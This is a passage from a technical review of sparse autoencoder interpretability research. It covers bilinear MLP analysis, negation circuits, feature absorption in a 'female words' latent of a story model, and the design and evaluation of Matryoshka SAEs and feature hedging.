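Pearce and colleagues tested the method more widely on the story model and two larger bilinear models, with 162 million and 335 million parameters, trained on a large collection of web text called FineWeb. About two thirds of the way through each model, they approximated every output latent with its largest eigenvectors. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of around 0.65 with the latent's activation, and two gave more than 0.75 for most latents. The results were similar on children's stories and web text, so the narrow vocabulary of TinyStories is not the only reason the method works.

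These correlations cover only tokens where the latent was active. They measure how well the approximation predicts the latent's strength on those tokens, but not how often it would predict activity when the latent is inactive. This omission is important for an AND, because the latent should be inactive when only one feature is present. The team reports that correlations are generally lower for inactive latents and attributes this to noise.

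The result also depended heavily on how long the SAE had trained. In the larger web model, the team trained five SAEs on the output of one MLP, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated their latents with two eigenvectors:

| Relative training length | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Share of loss recovered | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
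| Mean correlation | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The usual measures barely changed, but the mean correlation more than tripled. In the SAEs trained for less time, the latents formed a low-correlation group and a high-correlation group. With more training, the low-correlation group shrank and then vanished. The team describes this as a hidden transition near convergence. The mean was still rising at the last step, so even the longest run may have been too short.

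This may be the most useful finding for anyone who evaluates SAEs. The first SAE scored nearly as well as the last on reconstruction error and recovered loss, but a few directions in the model's weights explained its latents far less well. The low early correlations also show that the method doesn't find a simple explanation for just any direction an SAE supplies. But the comparison covers only one layer of one web model, and a latent that merges two features could still have a simple quadratic form.

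### Negation in larger models

The circuit covers only one step of the computation, within a single MLP. Its output latents fire on the word "not", before the model has written the adjective, so earlier layers must already have brought information about the story's mood to that position. The analysis does not trace how they did so. The team also did not intervene on the circuit, for instance by removing the negation input and checking whether the model still wrote "not safe".

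Later work on larger models traced some of these other steps. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) located much of the effect of negation in GPT-2 small in a few attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention step. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B move information about "not" to the word it negates, and MLPs in later layers then promote the right answer. In the story circuit, by contrast, "not" is the current word and the mood comes from earlier text. The Llama study also concluded that adding the representations of "not" and the negated word can't explain how the model processes the phrase, which agrees with the story circuit, where the effect comes from a product.

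In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) added or subtracted an SAE latent's decoder direction at one layer while language models translated short sentences. In each of the three models for which they had SAEs, changing a single latent was enough to turn "We will finish the chapter" into a negated sentence, or the reverse, in several languages. This is strong evidence that an SAE latent can control negation. It doesn't confirm the story circuit, because these latents represent negation in general, while the not-good latent represents the effect of negation on a particular mood. The story circuit hasn't been tested with this kind of intervention, though doing so would take little compute.

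### The special architecture

Few existing models have bilinear MLPs. Most recent open models use SwiGLU, a gated MLP that keeps an activation function. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes having to train a bilinear model from scratch as the main practical obstacle.

Bilinear MLPs appear to perform only slightly worse than SwiGLU ones. On TinyStories, Pearce and colleagues measured a loss of 1.337 for a bilinear model and 1.321 for a SwiGLU model after the same amount of data. With equal training time, the gap almost disappeared. *Tensor-transformer variants are surprisingly performant* (Riggs, 2026) reports that the two kinds of MLP also performed about equally well in models with about 500 million parameters trained on FineWeb. Making the attention step bilinear as well required about 4% more data.

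Training from scratch may not be necessary either. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the activation function from TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, over 400 million tokens of further training. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept the function.

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and approximate its MLPs. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derived formulas for the quadratic function closest to an ordinary or gated MLP, which makes the same eigenvector analysis possible. On handwritten digits, these functions explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. The formulas assume that the inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution or a mixture of several, and Belrose and Rigg did not test them on a language model.

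They also question whether SAEs learn features of the model or of the data. Bilinear weights only partly resolve this doubt. The weights show exactly how the MLP computes its output along a given direction, but in a model with several layers, an SAE still has to learn that direction from text. If the direction reflects a common phrase in TinyStories, the weights would explain how the model produces it without showing that the model uses it as one feature.

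In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) developed a measure that compares the functions of two bilinear models using only their weights, without data. They applied it to checkpoints of a two-layer language model. In principle, such a measure could be used to check whether a proposed decomposition computes the same thing as the original network, including on untested text. It does not apply to most current architectures.

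Finding the circuits remains difficult even in bilinear models. Riggs, a senior author of the work on comparing networks, wrote in 2026 that reverse-engineering a language task in one was "still really hard", and had not yet managed to interpret one the size of GPT-2 small. One alternative is a story model that provides its own ground truth. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a five-layer model of this kind and reports interpretable circuits for concrete story concepts.

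## How a "female words" feature breaks up as the dictionary grows

Researchers choose an SAE's dictionary size, and at other sizes the SAEs behind Anders's labels and the "not good" circuit would have had partly different latents. In December 2024, Noa Nabeshima published an experiment on how latents change with dictionary size in tinymodel, the 4-layer story model. In one example, a latent fires on words for girls and women. As the dictionary grows, this latent first stops firing on particular names and then disappears.

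### The same feature at different sizes

Nabeshima trained ordinary SAEs with 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 latents on the model's attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream. The three smallest sizes are unusual in having fewer latents than the activations have dimensions (768). They have no room for many specific concepts, so they tend to learn broad ones. Nabeshima calls all of these reference SAEs, because they show which latents a larger SAE keeps.

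The example comes from the residual stream just before the last layer's attention step. The last row of the table shows the closest match to latent 65 in a separate SAE with about 25,000 latents and an L0 of 30.

| Dictionary size | Latent | Fires on |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 65 | "she", "her", "girl" and girls' names, including Lily and Sue |
| 1,000 | 66 | much the same words, but often not Lily or Sue |
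| 1,000 | 359 | Lily, Lilly, Lila and Luna |
| 1,000 | 861 | Sue |
| 25,000 | closest match to 65 | forms of "she" |

Latent 65 also fires on rarer words such as "daughter", "aunt" and "queen", and on "pink" and "doll". The last two suggest that "female words" is only an approximate label, and that the latent responds to whatever these stories associate with girls.

Bricken and colleagues had already described feature splitting, in which several specific latents replace a general one as the dictionary grows. In their one-layer model, a latent for base64 text became three, one of which fired on digits. Latent 66 shows a related problem, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. The general latent remains, but it stops firing on cases that a more specific latent now covers. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) treats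 absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the specific categories is "none of the others". On that view, latent 66 represents female words other than Lily and Sue.

The larger dictionary adds information because it distinguishes Lily from Sue, but an accurate label for latent 66 must now include a list of exceptions. Once every name has its own latent, nobody can tell from the activations alone that the model treats some names as female. Tracing a circuit also becomes harder if a hundred name latents replace one.

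### Why training rewards the holes

Suppose the model represents "female" along a direction $f$ and "Lily" along a direction $l$, both of length 1 and at right angles. At the word "she" the activation is $f$, and at "Lily" it is $f + l$, because Lily is always female. An SAE with two latents can reconstruct both activations exactly in two ways. In the first, a "female" latent has direction $f$ and a "Lily" latent has direction $l$. In the second, the "Lily" latent has the merged direction $(f + l)/\sqrt{2}$ instead.

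| | Separate directions | Merged direction |
|---|---|---|
| General latent at "she" | 1 | 1 |
| Lily latent at "she" | 0 | 0 |
| General latent at "Lily" | 1 | 0 |
| Lily latent at "Lily" | 1 | 1.41 |
| L0 at "Lily" | 2 | 1 |
| L1 at "Lily" | 2 | 1.41 |

The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, but the sparsity penalty is lower for the merged direction, so training leads to that one. The encoder can keep the general latent inactive at "Lily" by measuring the activation along $f - l$, which gives 1 at "she" and 1 − 1 = 0 at "Lily".

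Chanin and colleagues prove a more general result, in which the specific latent takes over any fraction $\delta$ of the general direction. In their proof the L1 sum falls from 2 to 1, because they let the merged direction grow longer than 1. If its length stays fixed, the sum is

$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

This falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, so training favors a little more absorption at every step.

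Nabeshima used a penalty based on the logarithm of each latent's value instead of L1. This penalty grows more slowly at high values, so merging two weaker latents into one strong one reduces it by a larger fraction than it reduces L1. If the penalty on a value $z$ were $\ln(1 + z)$, for instance, merging would reduce it from 1.39 to 0.88, or by 36%, compared with 29% under L1. With TopK, merging frees one of the $k$ places for another latent.

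The calculation also explains why the holes appear only as the dictionary grows. The saving requires a separate latent for Lily, and in an SAE with 300 latents, that latent is more useful for something else. With 1,000 latents, a few names get their own, and the general latent stops firing on those names. Once most of the names have their own latents, the general latent has few words left to fire on.

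Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with synthetic data. They trained an SAE with four latents on four orthogonal features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. If the strength of the general feature varied slightly, the absorption was only partial. The general latent fired at 0.22 when both features had a strength of 1, but did not fire when the general feature dropped to 0.75. This could be why latent 66 often, but not always, fails to fire on Lily and Sue, though Nabeshima did not test this.

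### The evidence from first letters

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a larger model before Nabeshima looked for it in stories. They prompted Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, for the first letter of a word. For comparison, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples to detect a property from the activations. One SAE had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S", but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead.

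The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the residual stream. Removing the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the right letter. When the team took the S direction out of the latent and repeated the test, removing what was left had no significant effect. So the "short" latent contained the absorbed feature, and the model used that part of it to answer.

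To measure how common this is, the team looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the general latents fired. They counted such a word as absorbed if a single other latent, pointing at least slightly in the probe's direction, had by far the largest effect on the answer. This method probably underestimates the problem, because it ignores general latents that fire weakly and cases where several latents absorb a word together. The team still found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, reports average rates of up to about 0.35.

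Researchers were still proposing remedies in 2026. *C²R* (2026) adds a training penalty for spreading one feature over several latents, and Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build parent and child latents into the SAE. The meaning of the term isn't entirely settled. *HiPACE* (2026) uses it for the reverse case, in which a shared direction for fruit replaces the separate latents for apples and pears. It derives the sparsity penalty above which the shared direction gives a lower loss.

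### How the trees link latents

The latents in different SAEs have unrelated numbers, so Nabeshima needed a way to find the larger SAE's counterparts to latent 65. The method adapts a measure from Bricken and colleagues called masked cosine similarity. For a latent $A$ in the smaller SAE and $B$ in the larger one, it compares their values only on the tokens where $B$ is active:

$$s(A \to B) = \frac{\sum_{t:\,B_t > 0} A_t B_t}{\sqrt{\sum_{t:\,B_t > 0} A_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{t:\,B_t > 0} B_t^2}} \times \frac{\max B}{\max A}$$

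The last factor reduces the score of latents that never fire strongly. If the score is above 0.6, $B$ becomes a child of $A$. Repeating this step from each dictionary size to the next produces a tree.

The restriction to $B$'s tokens matters when one latent fires on far fewer tokens than the other. Suppose a general female-words latent fires with a value of 1 on 100 tokens, and a Lily latent fires with the same value on 10 of them. Their ordinary cosine similarity is 10/√(100 × 10), or about 0.32, even though the general latent fires on every Lily token. On the Lily tokens alone, the similarity is 1. The original measure calculates the similarity both ways and keeps the larger value. Nabeshima used only one direction, so that a link always runs from a general latent to one that fires on a subset of its tokens.

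Some latents have several possible parents, and the tree shows only the one with the highest score. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) caution in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that the trees are not a full map of the model. The trees bring together latents that are likely to show absorption, and Nabeshima picked the female-words example by hand. We therefore can't tell from the trees how many of a story model's features break up this way.

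A link also depends only on when latents fire. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can fire in exactly the same pattern and still have decoder directions at right angles, even if both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly. So the link between latent 65 and the Lily latent doesn't show that the Lily latent's direction contains a "female" part. Comparing the two decoder directions would test this. In the example with $f$ and $l$, their cosine similarity would be 0.71.

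### Does the model use a general "female" feature?

The general latent in the 1,000-latent SAE does not activate on "Lily" or "Sue". Nabeshima thinks that the model itself likely uses the general concept of female words, and that the larger SAE hides this. This is a plausible inference, since treating Lily, Sue and many other names alike could be a simpler way for the model to predict "she" after them. But the latent would be inactive on the same names even if the model did not use the general concept.

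Alternatively, the model may handle Lily separately. If a name is common enough in the training stories, the model might learn which words follow it without using a general concept. An SAE whose "female words" feature doesn't fire on Lily would then describe the model correctly, even though it disagrees with the list of features that generated the data. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* makes a similar point about the first-letter results, which compare SAEs with probes rather than with the model's own units.

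Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) raise a broader challenge in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They compared SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Some latents reduced the smaller SAE's error, which showed that its dictionary had been incomplete. Others increased the error because they repeated information the smaller SAE already had.

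An absorbed latent doesn't fit neatly into either group. In the example with $f$ and $l$, a small SAE with only the general latent reconstructs "Lily" as $f$ and misses $l$, so the error is 1. Adding the merged Lily latent changes the reconstruction to $2f + l$. This adds the missing $l$ but includes $f$ twice, so the error is still 1.

To test whether latents can be broken into simpler parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first one with 49,152 latents. The parts of a latent for Albert Einstein included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with E. The second SAE explained about 55% of the variation in the directions. They again attribute these composite latents to the sparsity penalty. With three colours and three shapes, six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time.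 The penalty is lower with nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", because only one is active at a time. The SAE can therefore learn the combinations even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

These results support half of Nabeshima's inference, because if the Einstein latent contains a "scientist" part, a Lily latent could well contain a "female" part. But they remove any reason to treat the 300-latent SAE as the correct one. A small dictionary has to use broad latents, so it would probably learn one for female words even if the model had only a cluster of similar directions for individual names.

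Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic that SAEs can find real units. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a close match in every larger SAE. Some general latents disappeared at middle sizes but came back at larger ones. For example, in the smallest SAE, a latent for words beginning with "a" fired on 96% of words beginning with "ab". The nearest equivalent fired on 24% of them at 2,048 latents, but on 95% at 131,072.

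The gap at middle sizes disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents per text as the largest. The female-words latent may therefore have broken up because L0 was too low, not simply because the dictionary grew. Chanin and colleagues had concluded that changing the size or sparsity would not be enough to solve absorption, though they studied a different kind of model and used dictionaries of at most about 65,000 latents. Training tinymodel's larger SAEs with a higher L0 would show whether the general latent returns.

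Even if the Lily latent did contain the general latent's direction, that would not prove that the model uses it. The test on "short" comes closer to showing this, and it could easily be applied to the stories. Researchers could remove that direction from the Lily latent and check whether the model became less likely to write "she" later in the sentence. Nabeshima did not report such a test.

Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. That might be 300 latents for a question about gender in the stories, and 1,000 or more for a question about a particular character. Nabeshima objects that a circuit may use both the general and the specific feature at the same point in the model, so no single size is enough. The Matryoshka SAE is designed to address this by nesting small dictionaries inside a large one.

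## Matryoshka SAEs: nested dictionaries tested on a story model

A Matryoshka SAE is a single large SAE whose first latents also have to work as a smaller SAE. For example, its first 300 latents might have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can without the rest. This favors keeping broad concepts among the early latents, while later ones can be as specific as "Lily". The name refers to Russian nesting dolls and comes from an earlier method for training embeddings whose first few numbers are useful on their own.

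Nabeshima published the design in the same post as the female-words example. A week later, Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda published tests of the same idea on Gemma 2 2B. They had developed it independently and chosen the same name. The 2025 paper by Bussmann and colleagues combined the two efforts.

### Ten losses from one set of latents

The encoder is the same as in an ordinary SAE and gives each latent one value. The difference is in the loss, which adds up the losses of several SAEs of different sizes:

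$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \Big( \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \lambda S_m \Big), \qquad \hat{x}_m = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i d_i$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents (a prefix), $S_m$ is the sparsity penalty on those latents, and $M$ is the set of prefix lengths. An ordinary SAE is the special case where $M$ contains only the full dictionary size.

Nabeshima used ten prefixes for each batch of activations. One was always the whole SAE, and the other nine had random lengths from a truncated Pareto distribution, which produces many short prefixes and few long ones. In the version that Bussmann and colleagues describe for a synthetic test, the chance that a prefix is longer than $m$ falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{m}$. With 25,000 latents, a random prefix would include the 100th latent about 9% of the time and the 10,000th about 0.4% of the time. Late latents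 would get very little training if the full SAE were not always included.

At every batch, Nabeshima also moved the latents that contributed most to the reconstruction toward the front, so that they would appear in the short prefixes. Nabeshima later doubted that this helped. Without reordering, the code was simpler, the reconstruction was slightly better for a given L0, and the SAE solved the synthetic test about as often.

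### Why the general latent keeps Lily

Take the earlier example, in which the activation is $f$ at "she" and $f + l$ at "Lily". An ordinary SAE lowers its sparsity penalty by turning the general latent off at "Lily" and giving the Lily latent a merged direction. Now suppose the general latent comes first and there are two prefixes, one with the general latent alone and one with both latents. The general latent has the same value in both, so it can't fire in the short prefix and stay off in the long one. These are the losses at "Lily", with an L1 penalty:

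| | Separate directions | Merged direction |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, general latent alone | 1 | 2 |
| L1, general latent alone | 1 | 0 |
| Squared error, both latents | 0 | 0 |
| L1, both latents | 2 | 1.41 |
| Total loss | 1 + 3λ | 2 + 1.41λ |

Separate directions give a lower total when λ is below about 0.63. An ordinary SAE's loss includes only the two rows for both latents, and the merged direction makes it lower at any λ.

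This protection depends on the order of the latents. If the Lily latent came first, it would have to reconstruct $f + l$ alone, and the merged direction would do that best. David Chanin, first author of the study that named absorption, raised this problem in comments on Nabeshima's post (*All of chanind's Comments + Replies*). For example, a parent feature might have strength 2 and be present 30% of the time, while its child has strength 10 and is present 15% of the time. Missing the parent adds an average squared error of 0.3 × 2² = 1.2, but missing the child adds 0.15 × 10² = 15. The SAE would probably learn the child first and merge the parent into it. Chanin added that this may never happen in real language models.

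Neighbouring latents are also poorly protected, because a prefix rarely ends between them. With the distribution above, a prefix would end between the 100th and 101st latents about once in 2,000 draws. Nabeshima suspected that this allows absorption when the child occurs about as often as the parent occurs without the child, since the two latents may then be adjacent.

### A test with known features

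Nabeshima first used synthetic data to test whether the method recovers true features. In this data, a child feature can occur only if its parent does, as "Lily" occurs only with "female". The feature directions were at right angles to each other, and the SAE had one latent per feature. The blog version used 30-dimensional activations, 20,000 training steps and a logarithmic sparsity penalty. The paper version used 20 features in 20 dimensions, 40,000 steps and an L1 penalty.

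In both cases, parent latents in the ordinary SAE stopped firing when one of their children was present, while those in the Matryoshka SAE kept firing. This happened on most runs. In the rest, usually one latent, but sometimes a few, got stuck in a bad state.

A later replication of the paper version put numbers on the difference:

| | Features cleanly recovered | Variance unexplained | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
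| Ordinary SAE | 11 of 20 | 0.000 | 0.86 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 20 of 20 | 0.021 | 1.13 |

The ordinary SAE reconstructed its inputs perfectly and activated fewer latents at a time (a lower L0), so it looked better on both standard measures even though it missed nearly half of the features. An average of 1.23 true features were present at a time, so its L0 was too low. Nobody knows the correct L0 for a story model, so the same mistake would look like an improvement.

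The test favours the Matryoshka design because the features form a strict tree, none of them overlap, and the SAE has the right number of latents. The test shows that nesting can prevent absorption under those conditions, but a real story model may not meet any of them.

### The female-words latent in tinymodel

Nabeshima then trained ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs at the same places in tinymodel as the reference SAEs. Each new SAE had about 25,000 latents and an L0 of 15, 30 or 60, and was trained on 100 million tokens, about a third of TinyStories.

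At an L0 of 30, the Matryoshka SAE had a latent whose activations correlated at 0.98 with those of latent 65, the female-words latent. The ordinary SAE's closest match fired only on forms of "she". In addition to its general female-words latent, the Matryoshka SAE had separate latents for Lily and Sue. Nabeshima still found some apparent cases of absorption, but they seemed rarer than in the ordinary SAE.

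To go beyond one example, Nabeshima calculated a mean maximum correlation. For every latent in a reference SAE, this measure finds the most strongly correlated latent in the large SAE, then averages those correlations:

$$\mathrm{MMC} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \max_{j} \, \mathrm{corr}(r, j)$$

$R$ is the set of latents in the reference SAE, and $j$ runs over all latents in the large SAE. If a broad latent has split into narrow ones, its best match will be poor and the average will fall.

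At the same L0, Matryoshka SAEs scored higher than ordinary ones at most places in the model, at least for the smaller reference SAEs. The two exceptions were the residual stream before the first layer and the output of the first attention step. Both are very early in the model, where activations depend mostly on the token itself. There may be fewer broad concepts to preserve there, but Nabeshima did not test this explanation.

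The reference SAEs and the prefixes of a Matryoshka SAE are all small dictionaries trained to reconstruct activations, so the loss pushes the early latents toward whatever a small SAE would learn. A high score confirms that this worked and that the large SAE still contains the broad latents, but it can't show that the model uses them. If small SAEs make a systematic mistake, a Matryoshka SAE that repeats it will still score well.

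Nesting also made reconstruction worse. At a given L0, a Matryoshka SAE often reconstructed activations only about as well as an ordinary SAE 0.4 times its size, so one with 25,000 latents would match an ordinary SAE with about 10,000. In the later replication on tinymodel, with 3,072 latents and an L0 of 30, the fraction of variance unexplained was 0.189 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.176 for the ordinary one.

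Some loss in reconstruction quality at a fixed L0 is unavoidable, because an SAE without absorption needs more active latents to represent the same features. Nabeshima concluded that comparing reconstruction at a fixed L0 is the wrong test, but did not have a better one. A less excusable problem was that the weaker activations of Matryoshka latents sometimes seemed harder to interpret. Small ordinary SAEs also had this problem to some extent, and Nabeshima did not know whether longer training would fix it.

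### What the early latents mix in

The latents in the synthetic test also had a small flaw. The decoder directions of parent latents contained a little of each child, and those of child latents contained a small negative component of the other children. Including every possible prefix in every batch did not remove the effect.

chanind traced it to a wrong assumption. The Matryoshka design relies on a small SAE learning a clean version of the parent feature. Chanin trained an SAE with a single latent on one parent and two children, and the latent learned the parent with some of each child mixed in. The first latent of a Matryoshka SAE learned the same mixture.

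Suppose, for example, that "female" is a parent feature with two children, Lily and Sue, that never occur together. When the parent is present, each child occurs with probability 0.4, and the parent occurs alone with probability 0.2. All three feature directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The activations, in the order (female, Lily, Sue), are (1, 1, 0) when Lily occurs, (1, 0, 1) when Sue occurs, and (1, 0, 0) when the parent occurs alone.

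If a single latent points exactly along the parent, it misses the whole child direction whenever a child is present. The average squared error is therefore 0.8. The best direction is the one that captures the most squared length on average, which is the top eigenvector of the matrix of average products:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.4 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its largest eigenvalue is 1.34. The average squared length of the activations is 1.8, so the error falls to 1.8 − 1.34 = 0.46. The eigenvector is (0.86, 0.36, 0.36), so the best single latent has a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the parent and 0.36 with each child. The error on the parent alone rises from 0 to 0.27, but at "Lily" and "Sue" it falls from 1 to 0.51.

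This calculation reproduces other details of the synthetic test. Nabeshima had noticed that parent latents fired slightly more strongly when a child was present. In the calculation, the general latent's value is 0.86 for the parent alone and 1.22 when a child is present. If it stays at 1.22 in the full SAE, the Lily latent has to supply the remainder, about (−0.05, 0.55, −0.45), which subtracts nearly as much of Sue as it adds of Lily. The small negative parent component also appeared in the synthetic test, but Nabeshima had no explanation for it.

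In reply, Nabeshima questioned whether the mixture is a mistake. The three activations form three clusters that point in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.5 or 0.71. A latent that represents "one of these three clusters is active" would reasonably point somewhere in the middle. Nabeshima conceded that researchers have no good answer to how an SAE should behave in such cases. Chanin answered that an SAE should find the true features when they are known, and that if it fails on simple data without superposition, its results on real models deserve little trust.

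Chanin has the better argument for the synthetic test, since its purpose was to recover known features. Nabeshima's reply is more convincing for tinymodel, where the general feature may just be a cluster of similar directions.

The mixture matters more when a child is common. If every child is rare, the amount of each one mixed into the parent is roughly its probability given the parent. A name that makes up 5% of female words would contribute about 0.05 times as much as the parent direction. Lily is probably a worse case than most, because the stories use a few names very often. Web text uses many different names, so there might be less mixing for any one of them.

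### Absorption and hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, named the problem and studied it more widely. An SAE hedges when it has too few latents for all the features and mixes correlated features into the latents it has. Unlike absorption, hedging comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse as the dictionary shrinks. Using a smaller SAE to avoid absorption therefore increases hedging.

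The team trained SAEs with a single latent on two synthetic features. When the features were independent, the latent learned one of them cleanly. When the second feature appeared in 20% of the cases where the first did, and never without it, the latent contained about a quarter as much of the second as of the first. The eigenvector calculation gives almost the same ratio, 0.24. A stronger L1 penalty did not help, because including the second feature doesn't make the latent fire on any more inputs.

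Hedging can also occur without a strict hierarchy. When two features tended not to occur together, the latent for one contained a negative amount of the other. When they tended to occur together without one implying the other, the latent mixed them unless the sparsity penalty was strong enough. This mixing could be why latent 65 also fires on "pink" and "doll", since it comes from a dictionary of only 300 latents, where hedging should be severe.

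The team looked for hedging in real models by adding 64 latents to SAEs already trained on Gemma 2 2B and continuing training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should shift along the new one's. The team measured this shift, subtracted the shift along random directions, and compared the result across dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was much stronger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but every SAE showed some. In one case, a new latent for CSS (code that sets the style of a web page) caused the largest change in an old latent for "rel", an HTML attribute that often links to CSS files.

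The short prefixes of a Matryoshka SAE act like very small SAEs, so Chanin and colleagues concluded that the design reduces absorption but increases hedging. They suggested balancing the two by weighting each prefix's loss. Absorption adds a negative amount of the child to the parent latent's encoder, and hedging adds a positive amount, so at some weight the two can roughly cancel. In a synthetic example with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the short prefix gave nearly perfect latents.

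On Gemma 2 2B, the team used five prefixes and set each prefix's weight to a fixed multiple of the next longer prefix's weight. With a multiple of about 0.75, which gives the shortest prefix a weight of 0.32, the SAE beat both the ordinary SAE and the standard Matryoshka SAE on several benchmarks and kept a good absorption score. But the team showed that one weight per prefix can't always cancel both effects for every feature.

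### The results on Gemma 2 2B

The 2025 paper's evidence from tinymodel is qualitative. Bussmann and colleagues present the female-words example but report no benchmark scores for tinymodel. Their scores come from Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 65,536 latents trained on 500 million tokens of general text.

These SAEs used BatchTopK instead of a sparsity penalty, and five fixed prefixes instead of random ones. The shortest contained 2,048 latents, nearly seven times as many as the reference SAE with latent 65. To measure absorption, the team used the first-letter task. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

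| | Matryoshka SAE | BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

This is a large reduction in absorption for a small loss in reconstruction. At higher L0 values, the language model predicted text about as well with either SAE's reconstruction in place. Automated interpretability scores were similar, though the Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train. The absorption rate covers only first letters, and the rate for female words or story openings might differ.

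The paper also tested which parts of the design matter. Random and fixed prefixes performed about equally well. Using ten prefixes instead of five reduced absorption slightly, but the reconstructions harmed the language model's predictions considerably more. Giving longer prefixes more weight improved those predictions but increased absorption, so the team recommended equal weights. The hedging study reached a different conclusion, partly because it also took into account scores other than absorption.

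Another variant prevented the losses of longer prefixes from changing the earlier latents. This lowered absorption at low L0 but hurt several other scores. Nabeshima had tried something similar and found that the later latents became much less interpretable. The early and later latents apparently need to adjust to each other, even though the early ones must also reconstruct the input without the later ones.

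Some of the other benchmark gains now look less certain. One test, spurious correlation removal, trains a classifier on biased data, such as text in which all the nurses are women. Researchers then remove the latents for gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising the profession. A second test, targeted probe perturbation, removes the latents for one category and checks that only the classifier for that category gets worse. Matryoshka SAEs did considerably better than the alternatives on both.

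Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that neither test should be used to compare SAEs. When the tests removed 500 latents, scores fell as an SAE trained for longer, which would imply that training makes SAEs worse. Changing only the test's random seed could also change scores considerably. The audit did not cover the absorption measure, so it does not undermine the strongest result for Matryoshka SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues found no clear advantage for Matryoshka SAEs on a model trained to play chess, where many features are known.

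### Larger synthetic tests

Results on larger synthetic datasets conflict. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) created activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with most of the features arranged in trees. They trained several kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents each. Matryoshka SAEs were best at recovering the true feature directions and detecting when a feature was present, though they explained less of the variance. None of the designs came close to recovering all the features.

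*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used the same benchmark and found the reverse. With 100 active latents, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 for the Matryoshka SAE. With 20 active latents, it was 0.64 and 0.31. The two studies used different training settings and slightly different metrics. In *Sanity Checks*, BatchTopK also scored far below TopK, although the two methods differ only in how they choose active latents. This suggests that training settings explain part of the gap, but the conflicting results leave it uncertain whether nesting helps recover known features.

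The theory in *HiPACE* has a gap at the same point. The paper derives a threshold for the sparsity penalty, below which a Matryoshka SAE keeps both the parent and child features, but the derivation assumes that the first latent points along the parent feature. The paper notes that the loss alone doesn't guarantee this, which is essentially Chanin's objection.

### Other nested designs

Several variants of the Matryoshka SAE change what is nested or how strict the nesting is. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* applies the idea to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It varies the number of active latents instead of the dictionary size, so a few latents have to give a rough reconstruction and additional latents fill in the details.

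The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues assigns each child latent to a parent and lets it fire only when the parent does. They argue that firing together is not enough to make two latents parent and child. In one of their SAEs, a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" also fired weakly on political words, so a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" looked like its child. They therefore also require the decoder directions of both parent and child to point toward the child concept.

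On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs, reconstructed activations better, and found more pairs that passed both checks. But the rigid tree structure left many latents that never fired.

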